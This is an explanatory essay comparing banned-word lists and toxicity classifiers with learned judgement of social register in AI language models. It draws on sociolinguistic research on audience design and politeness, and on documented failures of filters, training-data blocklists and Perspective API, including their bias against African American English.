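# Appropriate language in AI models: learned social register compared with banned words

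## How people fit their language to the listener and the occasion

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies offer these models to the public as chat assistants, writing aids and customer-service agents, and they want the wording to suit whoever reads it. Keeping out swearwords is not enough, because a reply can also be too blunt, too familiar, or too breezy for someone who has written in about a funeral.

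Developers can try to make a model's language appropriate in two broad ways. They can impose a lexical ban, a rule that blocks a word or phrase in every context, or they can train the model to judge which language suits the listener, the purpose and the occasion, as people learn to do while growing up. The choice depends partly on engineering and partly on how appropriateness works among people, which linguists and psychologists have studied since the 1960s. Most of the research suggests that offence depends on more than the words themselves, so even a good list of banned words would not be enough, though word choice also matters a good deal.

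### Where a developer can act on a model's wording

A developer can first limit unwanted language during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developer can leave out pages that contain listed words or that a program scores as offensive. The model then trains on less of that language, and on less of whatever else was on those pages.

Pretraining produces a text predictor, which may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good replies to sample prompts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of those replies more probable. In preference training, a person, or another model with written guidance, compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The model learns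 from many thousands of these preference pairs to favour replies like the better ones. Some methods first train a separate scoring model on the pairs and then adjust the assistant until its replies score highly, while others adjust the assistant on the pairs directly. Neither step needs a list of words. When a rater prefers a gentle reply for a bereaved user and a brisk one for a programmer, those choices teach the model the distinction without anyone having to write it down.

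A company that builds a service on the model can put written instructions before every conversation, such as a note that the users are children aged eight to ten, and users can add their own requests. Both change the model's behaviour without changing the model itself. The model's default is what it does when neither an instruction nor the context calls for something else.

The developer can also block words while the model is writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, and software can set the probability of chosen pieces to zero. This is the purest form of lexical ban because the software needs no information about who is reading.

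Finally, a separate program can check the finished reply before the user sees it. This may be a simple word filter, a toxicity classifier (a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be offensive or harmful), or a guard model (a language model that checks prompts or replies against a written content policy).

Blocking words and judging them in context can each happen at different stages. A developer can ban words from the training data before the assistant exists, and a guard model at the end may consider the whole conversation. These controls differ in how much of the situation they use, and linguists have described in some detail which parts of a situation matter.

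### Register, dialect and knowing when to speak

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. A legal letter and a chat between friends are in different registers, and the same person may write both within an hour. A dialect depends on which group the speaker belongs to more than on the occasion. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar, and its speakers have formal and casual registers within it. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A listener who puts the sentence down to carelessness has mistaken a feature of the speaker's dialect for a casual register.

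In 1964, Michael Halliday, Angus McIntosh and Peter Strevens distinguished varieties of language that depend on the user from those that depend on the use. Halliday later described situations by three properties: field, the activity and its subject matter; tenor, the participants and their relationships; and mode, the part that language plays, such as speech or writing, prepared or spontaneous. In *Register, Genre, and Style* (2009), Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad use a longer checklist: the participants, the relations among them, the channel, the circumstances of production, the setting, the purpose and the topic. They then count linguistic features across many texts and ask what use each feature has in its situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and contractions because the speakers are facing each other and have no time to edit. Academic prose packs information into long noun phrases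 because the writer has time and wants to be compact.

Registers differ mostly in how often a feature appears, and few words belong to only one register. A developer who wanted a model to write like a solicitor could not specify that style just by listing forbidden words, even with a long list.

Knowing a register includes knowing when to use it. The anthropologist Dell Hymes made this point against Noam Chomsky, who had defined a speaker's competence as knowledge of grammar. In Hymes's view, a child who might say any grammatical sentence at any moment would be a social monster. He proposed the broader term "communicative competence". A speaker who has it can sense whether an utterance is grammatical, whether the mind can handle it within the limits of memory and attention, whether it suits the context, and whether people actually say it. A ban on a word treats it as if it were not part of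 the language, even in contexts where it would be appropriate.

### Speaking for an audience

Hymes named the ability to speak appropriately but did not specify what speakers respond to. William Labov, who founded the quantitative study of variation in speech, had proposed that people speak more formally the more closely they attend to their own speech. In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the sociolinguist Allan Bell argued instead that speakers choose their style mainly for the people they think are listening.

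The idea came from research on radio news. In the doctoral thesis *The language of radio news in Auckland*, Bell (1977) analysed all the news that the city's stations broadcast on five days, surveyed the stations' audiences and counted five features of the language. All five varied with the social ranking of the audiences. The higher a station's audience ranked, the closer its language was to the BBC's, although Bell points out in *Leaving Home* that some community stations leaned towards local forms and some youth music stations towards American ones.

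Two of the stations made an almost perfect experiment because they belonged to the same public broadcaster and shared studios and newsreaders. YA, the national station, had a higher-status audience than ZB, the local community station, and the same person might read the news on both in one day. Bell counted how often four of these newsreaders voiced the *t* between vowels, which makes "writer" sound like "rider" and seems informal and American in New Zealand. All four did it more on ZB. The audience differed between the stations, while the reader, studio, institution and kind of text stayed the same. There is also no obvious reason why a professional would pay consistently less attention to the script on one station than on the other.

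The sociolinguist Nikolas Coupland has objected to this argument because it works by elimination. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell lists this among eight objections from Coupland's book *Style* (2007), including one that the theory makes too little of the speaker's creative freedom. Bell accepts some of them. A further complication is that the YA newsreaders suited their audience without talking like it. They were moving towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England. Their listeners did not speak that way but thought the news should sound like that.

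The rival attention theory also had weak support. Its main evidence was an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played white noise through headphones so that speakers could not hear themselves, and also had them turn away from the interviewer. Labov analysed one speaker's *th* in words like "them". Noise cut the share of standard pronunciations by 13 percentage points and turning away cut it by 4, which fits the attention theory. Bell then analysed the same speaker's *th* in words like "thing". Turning away cut the standard share by 24 points without noise and by 9 with it, while noise lowered the share by 10 points when the speaker faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when the speaker was turned away. Two sounds from one speaker cannot settle the dispute, but they show that losing sight of the listener could matter more than losing the sound of one's own voice.

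An audience has layers, and Bell gave each a name:

- The addressee is the person to whom the speaker is talking.
- An auditor is an accepted member of the conversation whom the speaker is not addressing just then, such as the third friend at a table.
- An overhearer is within earshot, and the speaker knows it, but has no part in the conversation.
- An eavesdropper listens without the speaker's knowledge, and so cannot affect the style.

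Bell predicted that the effect would weaken at each step from addressee to auditor to overhearer, and found figures in other people's fieldwork that fit. Derek Bickerton had recorded a Hawaiian creole speaker who shifted three features towards standard English by an average of 62 percentage points when addressing the researcher, and by 29 when the researcher only sat in with the group as an auditor. In Mats Thelander's Swedish recordings, the average shifts over twelve features were 28 and 12 points. Ellen Douglas-Cowie's results from a village in Northern Ireland were less regular. One villager shifted 61 points on the ending *-ing* when talking to an English visitor and 37 when the visitor was only an auditor. On another feature, the same villager shifted 26 points when addressing the visitor and not at all when the visitor was an auditor. Bell wondered whether the effect might halve at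 each step, but he called this pure supposition, and there were no counts for overhearers.

Language that suits its intended audience can still offend overhearers. At the end of an interview with *Playboy* during the 1976 presidential campaign, Jimmy Carter made some remarks about lust that included the word "screw". The remarks suited the interviewer and probably the magazine's usual readers, but they upset religious supporters who would never have read it. Anything a reader can copy and pass on, including a chatbot's reply, can reach overhearers of this kind.

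### Moving towards the listener, and away

The social psychologist Howard Giles argued that speakers adjust to one another for social reasons, above all to win approval. Convergence, also called accommodation, is moving one's way of speaking towards the other person's, for example by adopting a similar pace, accent or length of turn. Divergence is moving away from it to mark a difference. Speakers can also keep to their own style. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, an interviewer with an English accent belittled the Welsh language in front of adults who were learning it out of attachment to Wales. The learners answered in broader Welsh accents. A style that doesn't match the listener's may therefore be deliberate and competent.

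Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency talking with clients from six occupational classes. Bell took the assistant's speech to clients of her own class as a baseline and calculated how much of the distance to each other group's speech she covered. Across four features and five groups, the assistant converged in 12 of 20 cases, went past the clients' own level in four and moved away from it in four. She covered about 55 per cent of the distance on average with the three lower classes, but her shifts with the two higher classes were slight, and half of them were away from the clients' speech. Professional clients used the voiced *t* 0 per cent of the time and unskilled workers 80 per cent, while the assistant used it 26 per cent of the time with professionals and 67 per cent with unskilled workers.

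So even a salesperson with good reason to please stopped well short of imitation. Bell suggested that when people strongly want approval, the best amount of convergence is a little more than halfway. He based this guess on two cases, the salesperson and a sociolinguist speaking to his own interviewees. The evidence that convergence has a limit is firmer. In an experiment by Giles and Philip Smith, listeners found speakers who converged too much patronising or ingratiating.

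Time and acquaintance also affect how people speak. Douglas-Cowie's villagers used fewer standard forms in the second hour with the English visitor than in the first. The travel assistant dropped the *h* in words like "house" 60 per cent of the time when discussing work with colleagues, but at most 35 per cent of the time with any group of clients. Her colleagues' familiarity, rather than their social class, predicted the higher rate.

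Speakers who adapt their language to a listener may misjudge that listener. Leslie Beebe had people talk to two interviewers who both spoke native, standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese interviewer, the speakers shifted to Chinese-influenced vowels. They were adapting to a stereotype, which took them further from the way the interviewer actually spoke. A list of banned words avoids this error because using it doesn't require guessing the listener's ethnicity, though it has other faults.

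### Face, and the weight of an utterance

*Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978) first set out the standard theory of why people usually take offence at what others say. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the public standing that people claim for themselves and try to protect for one another. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free of imposition. Many ordinary utterances are face-threatening acts, which put one or the other at risk. A criticism threatens the listener's positive face, a request threatens their negative face, and a refusal may threaten both.

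Someone who has such an act to perform can choose how much to soften it. Suppose the neighbour's music is too loud. From the least careful to the most careful, the options are:

- Bald on record, with no softening: "Turn that down."
- Positive politeness, which claims friendship or common ground: "Great song, mate, but shall we give it a rest for tonight?"
- Negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly turn the music down a little?"
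- Off record, a hint that the speaker can later disown: "These walls are terribly thin, aren't they?"
- Saying nothing and buying earplugs.

Haugh and Kadar (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, describe negative politeness as the speaker's avoidance of presuming or coercing, and positive politeness as the claim to share ground with the hearer and cooperate. Which option a speaker takes depends, in the theory, on how weighty the act is, and Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, wrote the weight as a sum:

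W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener. P is the power that the listener has over the speaker. R is how large an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Asking for the time ranks low and asking for a loan ranks high. Speakers estimate each factor roughly, and as W rises they choose more cautious options further down the list. In an emergency, such as a fire, they may skip the estimate and just shout "Get out!", because nobody minds the bluntness.

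The values change with the situation, even between the same two people. A bank manager normally has power over a poor customer, but Brown and Levinson observe that the customer has power over the manager when serving on the jury at the manager's trial. Because the formula adds the three values together, a listener who hears an elaborately polite request cannot tell from the wording alone whether the speaker considers the listener a stranger or a superior, or the favour a large one. The formula has no term for vocabulary, and a speaker can threaten face badly in words that no banned-word filter would stop.

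Brown and Levinson found parallels among three unrelated languages, English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal, close enough to propose a universal model of politeness. East Asian linguists were the most persistent critics of that claim. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the theory starts from an individual guarding a private territory, whereas a Japanese speaker's main concern is to acknowledge their place in relation to others. In her example, "Today is Saturday" threatens nobody's face, yet a Japanese speaker has to choose among plain, polite and very polite forms of the verb. Sachiko Ide made a similar case in 1989, arguing that speakers use honorifics because social convention requires them, not as a tactic. Gu Yueguo and LuMing Robert Mao argued that face in Chinese depends more on the community's regard than on an individual's wants.

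Brown and Levinson's theory already partly answered this objection. They claimed that only the two wants themselves were universal, and expected cultures to differ over what counts as an imposition, how much power and distance weigh, and whose approval matters. They regarded honorifics as polite strategies that had become part of the grammar. Haugh and Kadar explain that, on this view, comparison is possible only because of the shared notion of face, which lets a researcher sort cultures and smaller groups by the kind of politeness they prefer.

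The reply works better for requests and criticisms than for Matsumoto's example about Saturday, which has no act to soften. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* treats politeness as both a strategy and a form of social indexing (a way of marking people's relative social positions), which seems the better description. Distance, power and imposition are still useful to consider in any language, but a speaker who gives them the same weights in another culture as in their own will misjudge how polite to be.

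### What makes swearing offensive

In *The pragmatics of swearing*, Jay and Janschewitz (2008) dispute the classic theory's view of swearing as mainly something a considerate speaker avoids. They argue that most swearing does not fit this description. Of the thousands of instances they and their colleagues had recorded in public places, most were conversational, neither heated nor rude, and none led to physical violence. Swearing can be friendly, as when a dinner guest swears in praise of the pie, or it can be an attack. It can also be neither polite nor impolite, as when someone hits a thumb with a hammer.

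To find out what people's judgements depend on, the two psychologists gave questionnaires to 121 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, 68 of them native speakers of English. The questionnaires described 81 scenarios, covering every combination of three speakers (a dean, a student, a janitor), three places (the dean's office, a dormitory room, a parking lot) and nine words. Three of the words were mild, such as "crap"; three were of middling strength, such as "bastard"; and three were strong, such as "fuck". The students rated how offensive and how likely each scenario would be, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

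The speaker, the place and the word all affected how offensive and how likely students rated the swearing, and the effect of each depended on the others. Students found it less appropriate for a dean to swear than for a student, but they found a dean's swearing more appropriate in the dean's office than anywhere else on campus. They thought it very inappropriate for a student to swear in the dean's office but perfectly acceptable in the dormitory. On the whole, students rated more offensive scenarios as less likely (a correlation of −0.44).

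Among native speakers, average offensiveness differed by 2.74 points between the strong words and the mild ones, but by only 1.06 points between the dean and the student. The F statistics, which compare the variation due to a factor with the unexplained variation, give a rough ranking of the factors. For offensiveness, F was 577 for the word, 351 for the place and 98 for the speaker. For likelihood, it was 581 for the place, 378 for the word and 333 for the speaker. The large effect of the word on offensiveness is a reason not to dismiss word lists altogether. A list can separate strong words from mild ones, but it misses the large effect of the place.

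The experiment varied only the speaker and the place, not the listener. In a typical question, students rated how likely it would be to hear a dean say "idiot" in a dormitory room, without being told who was listening or what the dean was talking about. Jay and Janschewitz conclude that appropriateness depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. This is plausible and agrees with other work they review, but these ratings did not test it. The students were also imagining scenes on a campus where swearing was normal. The experiment also left out slurs, whose effect can depend on who is speaking.

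The results for non-native speakers suggest that people learn this sensitivity slowly. Those who became fluent at 12 or later gave an average offensiveness rating of 4.13, against 3.01 for those who were fluent earlier. Jay and Janschewitz had predicted the opposite because they expected words learned late to carry less emotion. They attribute the result to late learners knowing very well which words are taboo but having less sense of when the context excuses them. Native speakers' ratings also differed slightly more between mild and strong words and between speakers, though these effects only just reached statistical significance. If the explanation is right, late learners begin with something like a list of taboo words and learn the exceptions with experience. Children seem to do the same, since, as Jay (2009) notes, no one is born knowing taboo words.

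Power affects whose judgement of appropriate language prevails, and judging words by their context is fair only if the person judging is fair. Jay and Janschewitz cite research by Rob White in Australia, where police routinely arrested Indigenous boys for "offensive" words that the same officers used freely in public.

### One criticism, three listeners

A speaker might say "this draft is shit" about the listener's writing to a close friend who has asked for a frank opinion, as a manager to an employee in the first week of the job, or in a letter to a client. Each factor is scored from 1 to 5, and a 3 for P means that the two are equals. The scores are invented, but most readers would probably put them in the same order.

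| | Close friend | New employee | Client, by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (D) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Listener's power (P) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Imposition (R) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight (W) | 5 | 9 | 13 |

With the friend, the weight is low, so the bald version will do. It may even be a compliment to the friendship, because it implies that neither of them needs protecting. That changes if the draft is a eulogy for the friend's mother, which raises R, or if the friend's new boss is at the table too, which adds an auditor.

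A writer could make the same criticism to a client without lowering the client's standing: "We recommend substantial changes to the second and fourth sections before this goes to your board." This wording also remains appropriate if someone forwards the letter, which matters because business letters reach people the writer will never meet.

The employee's sum is lower than the client's only because a new employee has no power over the manager. W measures the risk to the speaker, not the harm to the listener, and a manager risks little by being crude to a newcomer. But the newcomer cannot answer back, and has no history with the manager from which to tell a bad mood from a verdict. The low P is realistic about how bosses talk, but it is a poor guide to how they should talk. A considerate manager would do better to say, "The structure isn't working yet. Start from the customer's question, and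 we'll go through the second half together this afternoon."

The swearword is at most part of the problem in each of the three cases. The client would be just as insulted to read "this draft is an embarrassment to your company", which contains no word that anyone would ban. "This draft is shit-hot" threatens nobody's face, but it would break the register of the letter, though it would pass without notice between friends. A filter that blocks "shit" would remove this praise along with the criticism, and would let the sentence about embarrassment through.

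## What word lists and toxicity scores can and cannot separate

A filter that removes "shit" from a reply is a short program with a list of words, and it usually works in three steps. First, it normalises the text so that small differences in spelling do not hide a match. It lowercases capitals, strips accents, collapses repeated letters ("shiiit") and may convert digits and symbols into the letters they resemble ("sh1t"). Next, it searches for the listed words anywhere in the text, even inside longer words (substring matching), or splits the text at spaces and punctuation and compares each word with the list (whole-word matching). Finally, it can block the message, mask the word with dashes or, if a language model wrote the text, discard the reply and have the model generate another.

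Substring matching causes the best-known mistake. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL would not let people in the English town of Scunthorpe open accounts, because the name's second to fifth letters spell "cunt". Engineers call this kind of false match the Scunthorpe problem, and companies still run into it. In October 2026 Chaosium, the publisher of the role-playing game *Call of Cthulhu*, renamed the god Shub-Niggurath "Shub-Gorath". Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, reports that the company cited algorithmic filters and players' comfort.

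Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it doesn't help when the innocent word and the offensive one have the same spelling. In 2018 the American grocery chain Publix sold a graduation cake that read "Summa --- Laude", with "cum" masked. Replacing a word with a milder one can be worse than masking it. The news site OneNewsNow automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual", and in 2008 it published a story that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual". Operators can keep a list of exceptions, but they usually think of each one only after the filter has made a mistake.

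People respell words to get them past filters, and operators respond with heavier normalisation, which creates more accidental matches. A program that deletes spaces to catch "s h i t" will also find the word in "wash it". In the New Zealand town of Whakatāne, a filter that matched words by their sound blocked searches for the town's name. Hotmail once advised a customer called Craig Cockburn to spell his surname with a zero, a kind of substitution that normalisation is designed to reverse.

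Even a correct match doesn't show what the writer was doing with the word. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "You bastard", from mentioning it, as in "'bastard' once meant a child of unmarried parents". Dictionaries, court reports and complaints about abuse contain many mentions of offensive words. Names cause a similar problem. When the testing firm Vals counted swearwords in AI models' working notes in November 2026, it left out the programming language Brainfuck and a genetic label, *FucK* (Wilton, *Sweary AI*, 2026).

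### The fewest mistakes a filter can make

Better matching can't remove every error, and a little arithmetic shows how many must remain. Suppose that a certain wording is acceptable in a share p of its uses. A filter that has only the wording to go on cannot tell the acceptable uses from the others. If it blocks them all, it is wrong about a share p. If it lets them all through, it is wrong about 1 − p. It could also block at random, with probability b, and its share of errors would then be

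b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two:

share of errors ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

More sophisticated software doesn't change the result, because p describes how people use the wording. The table applies the formula to 1,000 uses of each of three words on a general chat service, with invented values of p.

| Wording | p | Errors if blocked | Errors if allowed | Fewest possible |
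|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild swearword ("crap") | 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Medical term ("rectum") | 0.99 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| A slur | 0.40 | 400 | 600 | 400 |

The medical term doesn't belong on the list. The slur belongs there if all errors count equally, but banning it still removes 400 acceptable uses, such as quotations, reports of abuse and friendly uses within the group it targets.

Errors rarely count equally. If letting a bad use through does c times as much harm as blocking a good one, blocking is the better rule whenever c is greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold is about 0.67 for the slur, 9 for "crap" and 99 for the medical term. An operator can therefore reasonably ban a word that is acceptable most of the time if its bad uses do enough harm.

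A filter can get below the limit only by using more information. Suppose someone types a swearword 1,000 times, 800 times to friends who don't mind and 200 times to an employer who does, so p is 0.8. A filter that uses only the word must make at least 200 mistakes, while one that also uses the recipient can avoid them all. Real contexts are less clear-cut, but each has its own p and so its own limit. The average of these limits, weighted by how often each context occurs, is never higher than the limit for all the contexts together.

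### Filters after, during and before writing

The simplest place for a filter is after the system has produced its answer. In 2011 Eric Brown, a research scientist at IBM, fed the Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions, into the company's question-answering system Watson. He wanted Watson to handle expressions such as "OMG" and "hot mess". According to Wilton, Watson began to put "bullshit" in its answers, and the team quickly added filters to remove profanity. Such a filter cleans up the output but doesn't teach the system when "bullshit" would be welcome.

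Filtering during generation is more complicated. A model builds its text from tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and a fragment of a rude word may also be part of a harmless one. If the software blocks that fragment everywhere, the model can't use it to write either word. A more precise filter blocks the last fragment only when the preceding ones spell the rest of the banned word. The model may still build the word from other fragments or use an insult that isn't on the list, because the filter blocks only one way to finish a sentence that was already leading to an insult.

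The best-documented case of filtering training data is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. C4 excludes every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes "sex", was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

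Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, or about 8 per cent, but cut tokens from 198 billion to 156 billion, or 21 per cent. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. One listed word was enough to remove a page, and a long page has more chances to contain one.

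To find out what the lost pages were about, the researchers had a program sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. The researchers also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. So the list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

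The list also affected dialects unevenly, removing 42 per cent of the pages in AAE, 32 per cent of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned these labels by vocabulary. Some of the words it associates with AAE are probably on the list, so part of the gap may come from the method. AAE was already scarce before filtering, since its 0.07 per cent share of the finished corpus implies an earlier share of only about 0.11 per cent. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. They expect models trained on the filtered text to do poorly with text by and about minorities, although they did not train models to test this.

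Later corpora used word lists more indirectly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web address filter that drops 4.6 million blocked domains, then scores the remaining addresses for listed words, weighted by severity. A rude word in the middle of a medical article therefore has no effect at this stage. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that blocks a whole website when too large a share of its pages contain banned expressions. The team set the thresholds by hand to catch as much harmful text as possible, and they acknowledge that the block list includes many harmless sites.

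### Apple's graded list

Most lists treat a word as either banned or allowed. Apple's dictionary for Mac computers makes finer distinctions. Sverre (2026), in *I Dumped Apple's Fucking Word List*, extracted the dictionary's ratings for 199,000 English words. It has three tiers for doubtful words (vulgar, offensive and sensitive) and up to eleven topic labels, such as sex, drugs and religion. A program that uses these ratings could withhold a vulgar word from its suggestions and still suggest a sensitive one.

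A separate database is meant to record which swearwords the user types and keeps, for each app and each recipient. When the autocorrect software ranks its suggestions, it checks whether the user has established the word in that setting. If not, it favors the clean alternative. The same person can then write "fucking" to a friend and still get "ducking" in an email to the boss. Bell called the recipient the addressee, and recording each one separately lets a filter get past the limit that applies to wording alone. The counts show only what the writer chose to send, not how the recipient took it.

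Sverre worked out this behaviour from the layout of the database and the names of functions in Apple's software, but didn't manage to see it happen. The database on Sverre's computer was empty, and it stayed empty after an AI agent typed several swearwords into a text editor. On some Macs, a missing folder prevents the system from creating the database, and no error message appears.

A list that grades words can still grade them badly. Apple's dictionary rates "Oedipus" as vulgar, "Tom" and "Mick" as offensive, and "niggle" and "underling" as sensitive. "Mick" is far more often a name than a slur for an Irish person.

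### From a list to a score

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using a list of forbidden words. Its developers collect thousands or millions of comments, pay people to label them as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the labels. The model gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks texts that score above a chosen threshold. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

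The classifier works from the whole text, so it can separate uses that a list can't. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give two test sentences that share a swearword: "That's a great fucking idea" and "What is it with you fucking women?" They report that the four systems in an earlier study handled harmless swearing like that in the first sentence almost perfectly.

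The limit on errors still applies, but p now refers to the entire message and will usually be closer to 0 or 1 than it is for a single word. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old might receive from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The text is identical in both cases, so no classifier that uses only the text can give the two messages different scores.

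Classifiers often do worse than this limit requires because they rely too heavily on single words. Suppose that "gay" occurs in 3 per cent of the toxic comments in the training data and in 0.5 per cent of the others. The word then multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by six. If one comment in ten is toxic, the probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent from that word alone. These numbers are invented, but in Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" did score as toxic. The rest of a sentence can offset the effect of such a word, but only if the model has trained on enough harmless sentences that contain the word.

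### Dialect and the people who label

The labels can be wrong, especially when the annotators don't know who was speaking. Sap, Card and colleagues ran pairs of phrases through Perspective in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 per cent, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 per cent. Speakers of African American English understand the second phrase as harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 7 per cent, and "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90 per cent.

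The researchers then traced the problem to the training data, two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In both, tweets in AAE were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The people who assembled the smaller collection had started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, so a word list had influenced the classifier's training data.

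Classifiers trained on these tweets reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26.0 and 4.5 per cent, respectively, as abusive. Overall accuracy hid this difference because the first classifier was right more often about AAE tweets (94.3 per cent) than White-aligned ones (87.5 per cent), presumably because annotators had called most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier had learned to reproduce their labels.

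Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets to rule out a quirk of the two collections. The classifiers labeled tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive or abusive about twice as often as White-aligned tweets. When the researchers grouped tweets by the race that users had reported in a survey, tweets by Black users were labeled this way about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. The researchers had to assume that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average, and they acknowledge that they could not check this.

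Their last experiment suggests that context can change the labels. They asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5 per cent of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions named the tweet's dialect and to 30.1 per cent when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the tweets had not changed, so the earlier labels partly reflected the annotators' lack of context.

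*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the bias persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. The model rated AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

### What the newer systems can tell apart

Sabadin and colleagues compared a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models in eleven languages, using public test sentences. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech on the surface, for example because they quoted an abusive remark to reject it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearwords or explicit insults. The table gives the results for English and Arabic.

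| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | English: separation | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Arabic: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 4.3% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 43.9% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 43.4% | 49.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
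| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Native speakers | | | 0.99 | | | 0.86 |

For the systems that give scores, "separation" is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The word list and the native speakers produce only yes-or-no results, so their separation is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

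In English, the word list did worse than chance at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones. Adding common words back didn't help much, as the longer list missed 45.7 per cent of the hateful sentences and flagged 70.2 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier was hardly better at telling the two apart. It was also poorly calibrated across languages: its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with the same 0.5 threshold for both.

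The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine of the languages, but still fell short of native speakers in nearly all of them. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, they were hardly better than the small one. The word list matched none of the Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries were in a different script. It therefore flagged no harmless sentences, which would count in its favor on a measure of overblocking, but it also missed all the hateful ones.

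The test is hard for word lists because it leaves out the open slurs they catch best. The guard models were also built for a different job, judging requests to a chatbot. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that vocabulary is a poor guide. They declare this interest, and others can rerun the test because its sentences and models are openly available. The results are good evidence that current systems still confuse hateful sentences with harmless lookalikes, but they don't give the error rate for ordinary messages, most of which are neither.

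### The end of Perspective API

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. It was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool has fallen and its own mission has changed.

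Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and think researchers relied on it too heavily. Perspective's scores did not reflect who was speaking or what came before, and covered only the first 501 characters of a text. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 per cent and the ranking of 37 language models changed.

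Developers also used Perspective both to remove toxic pages from training data and to grade the finished models, which made its mistakes hard to notice. If Perspective wrongly removed harmless AAE pages, a model that avoided AAE would later get a good score from the same tool.

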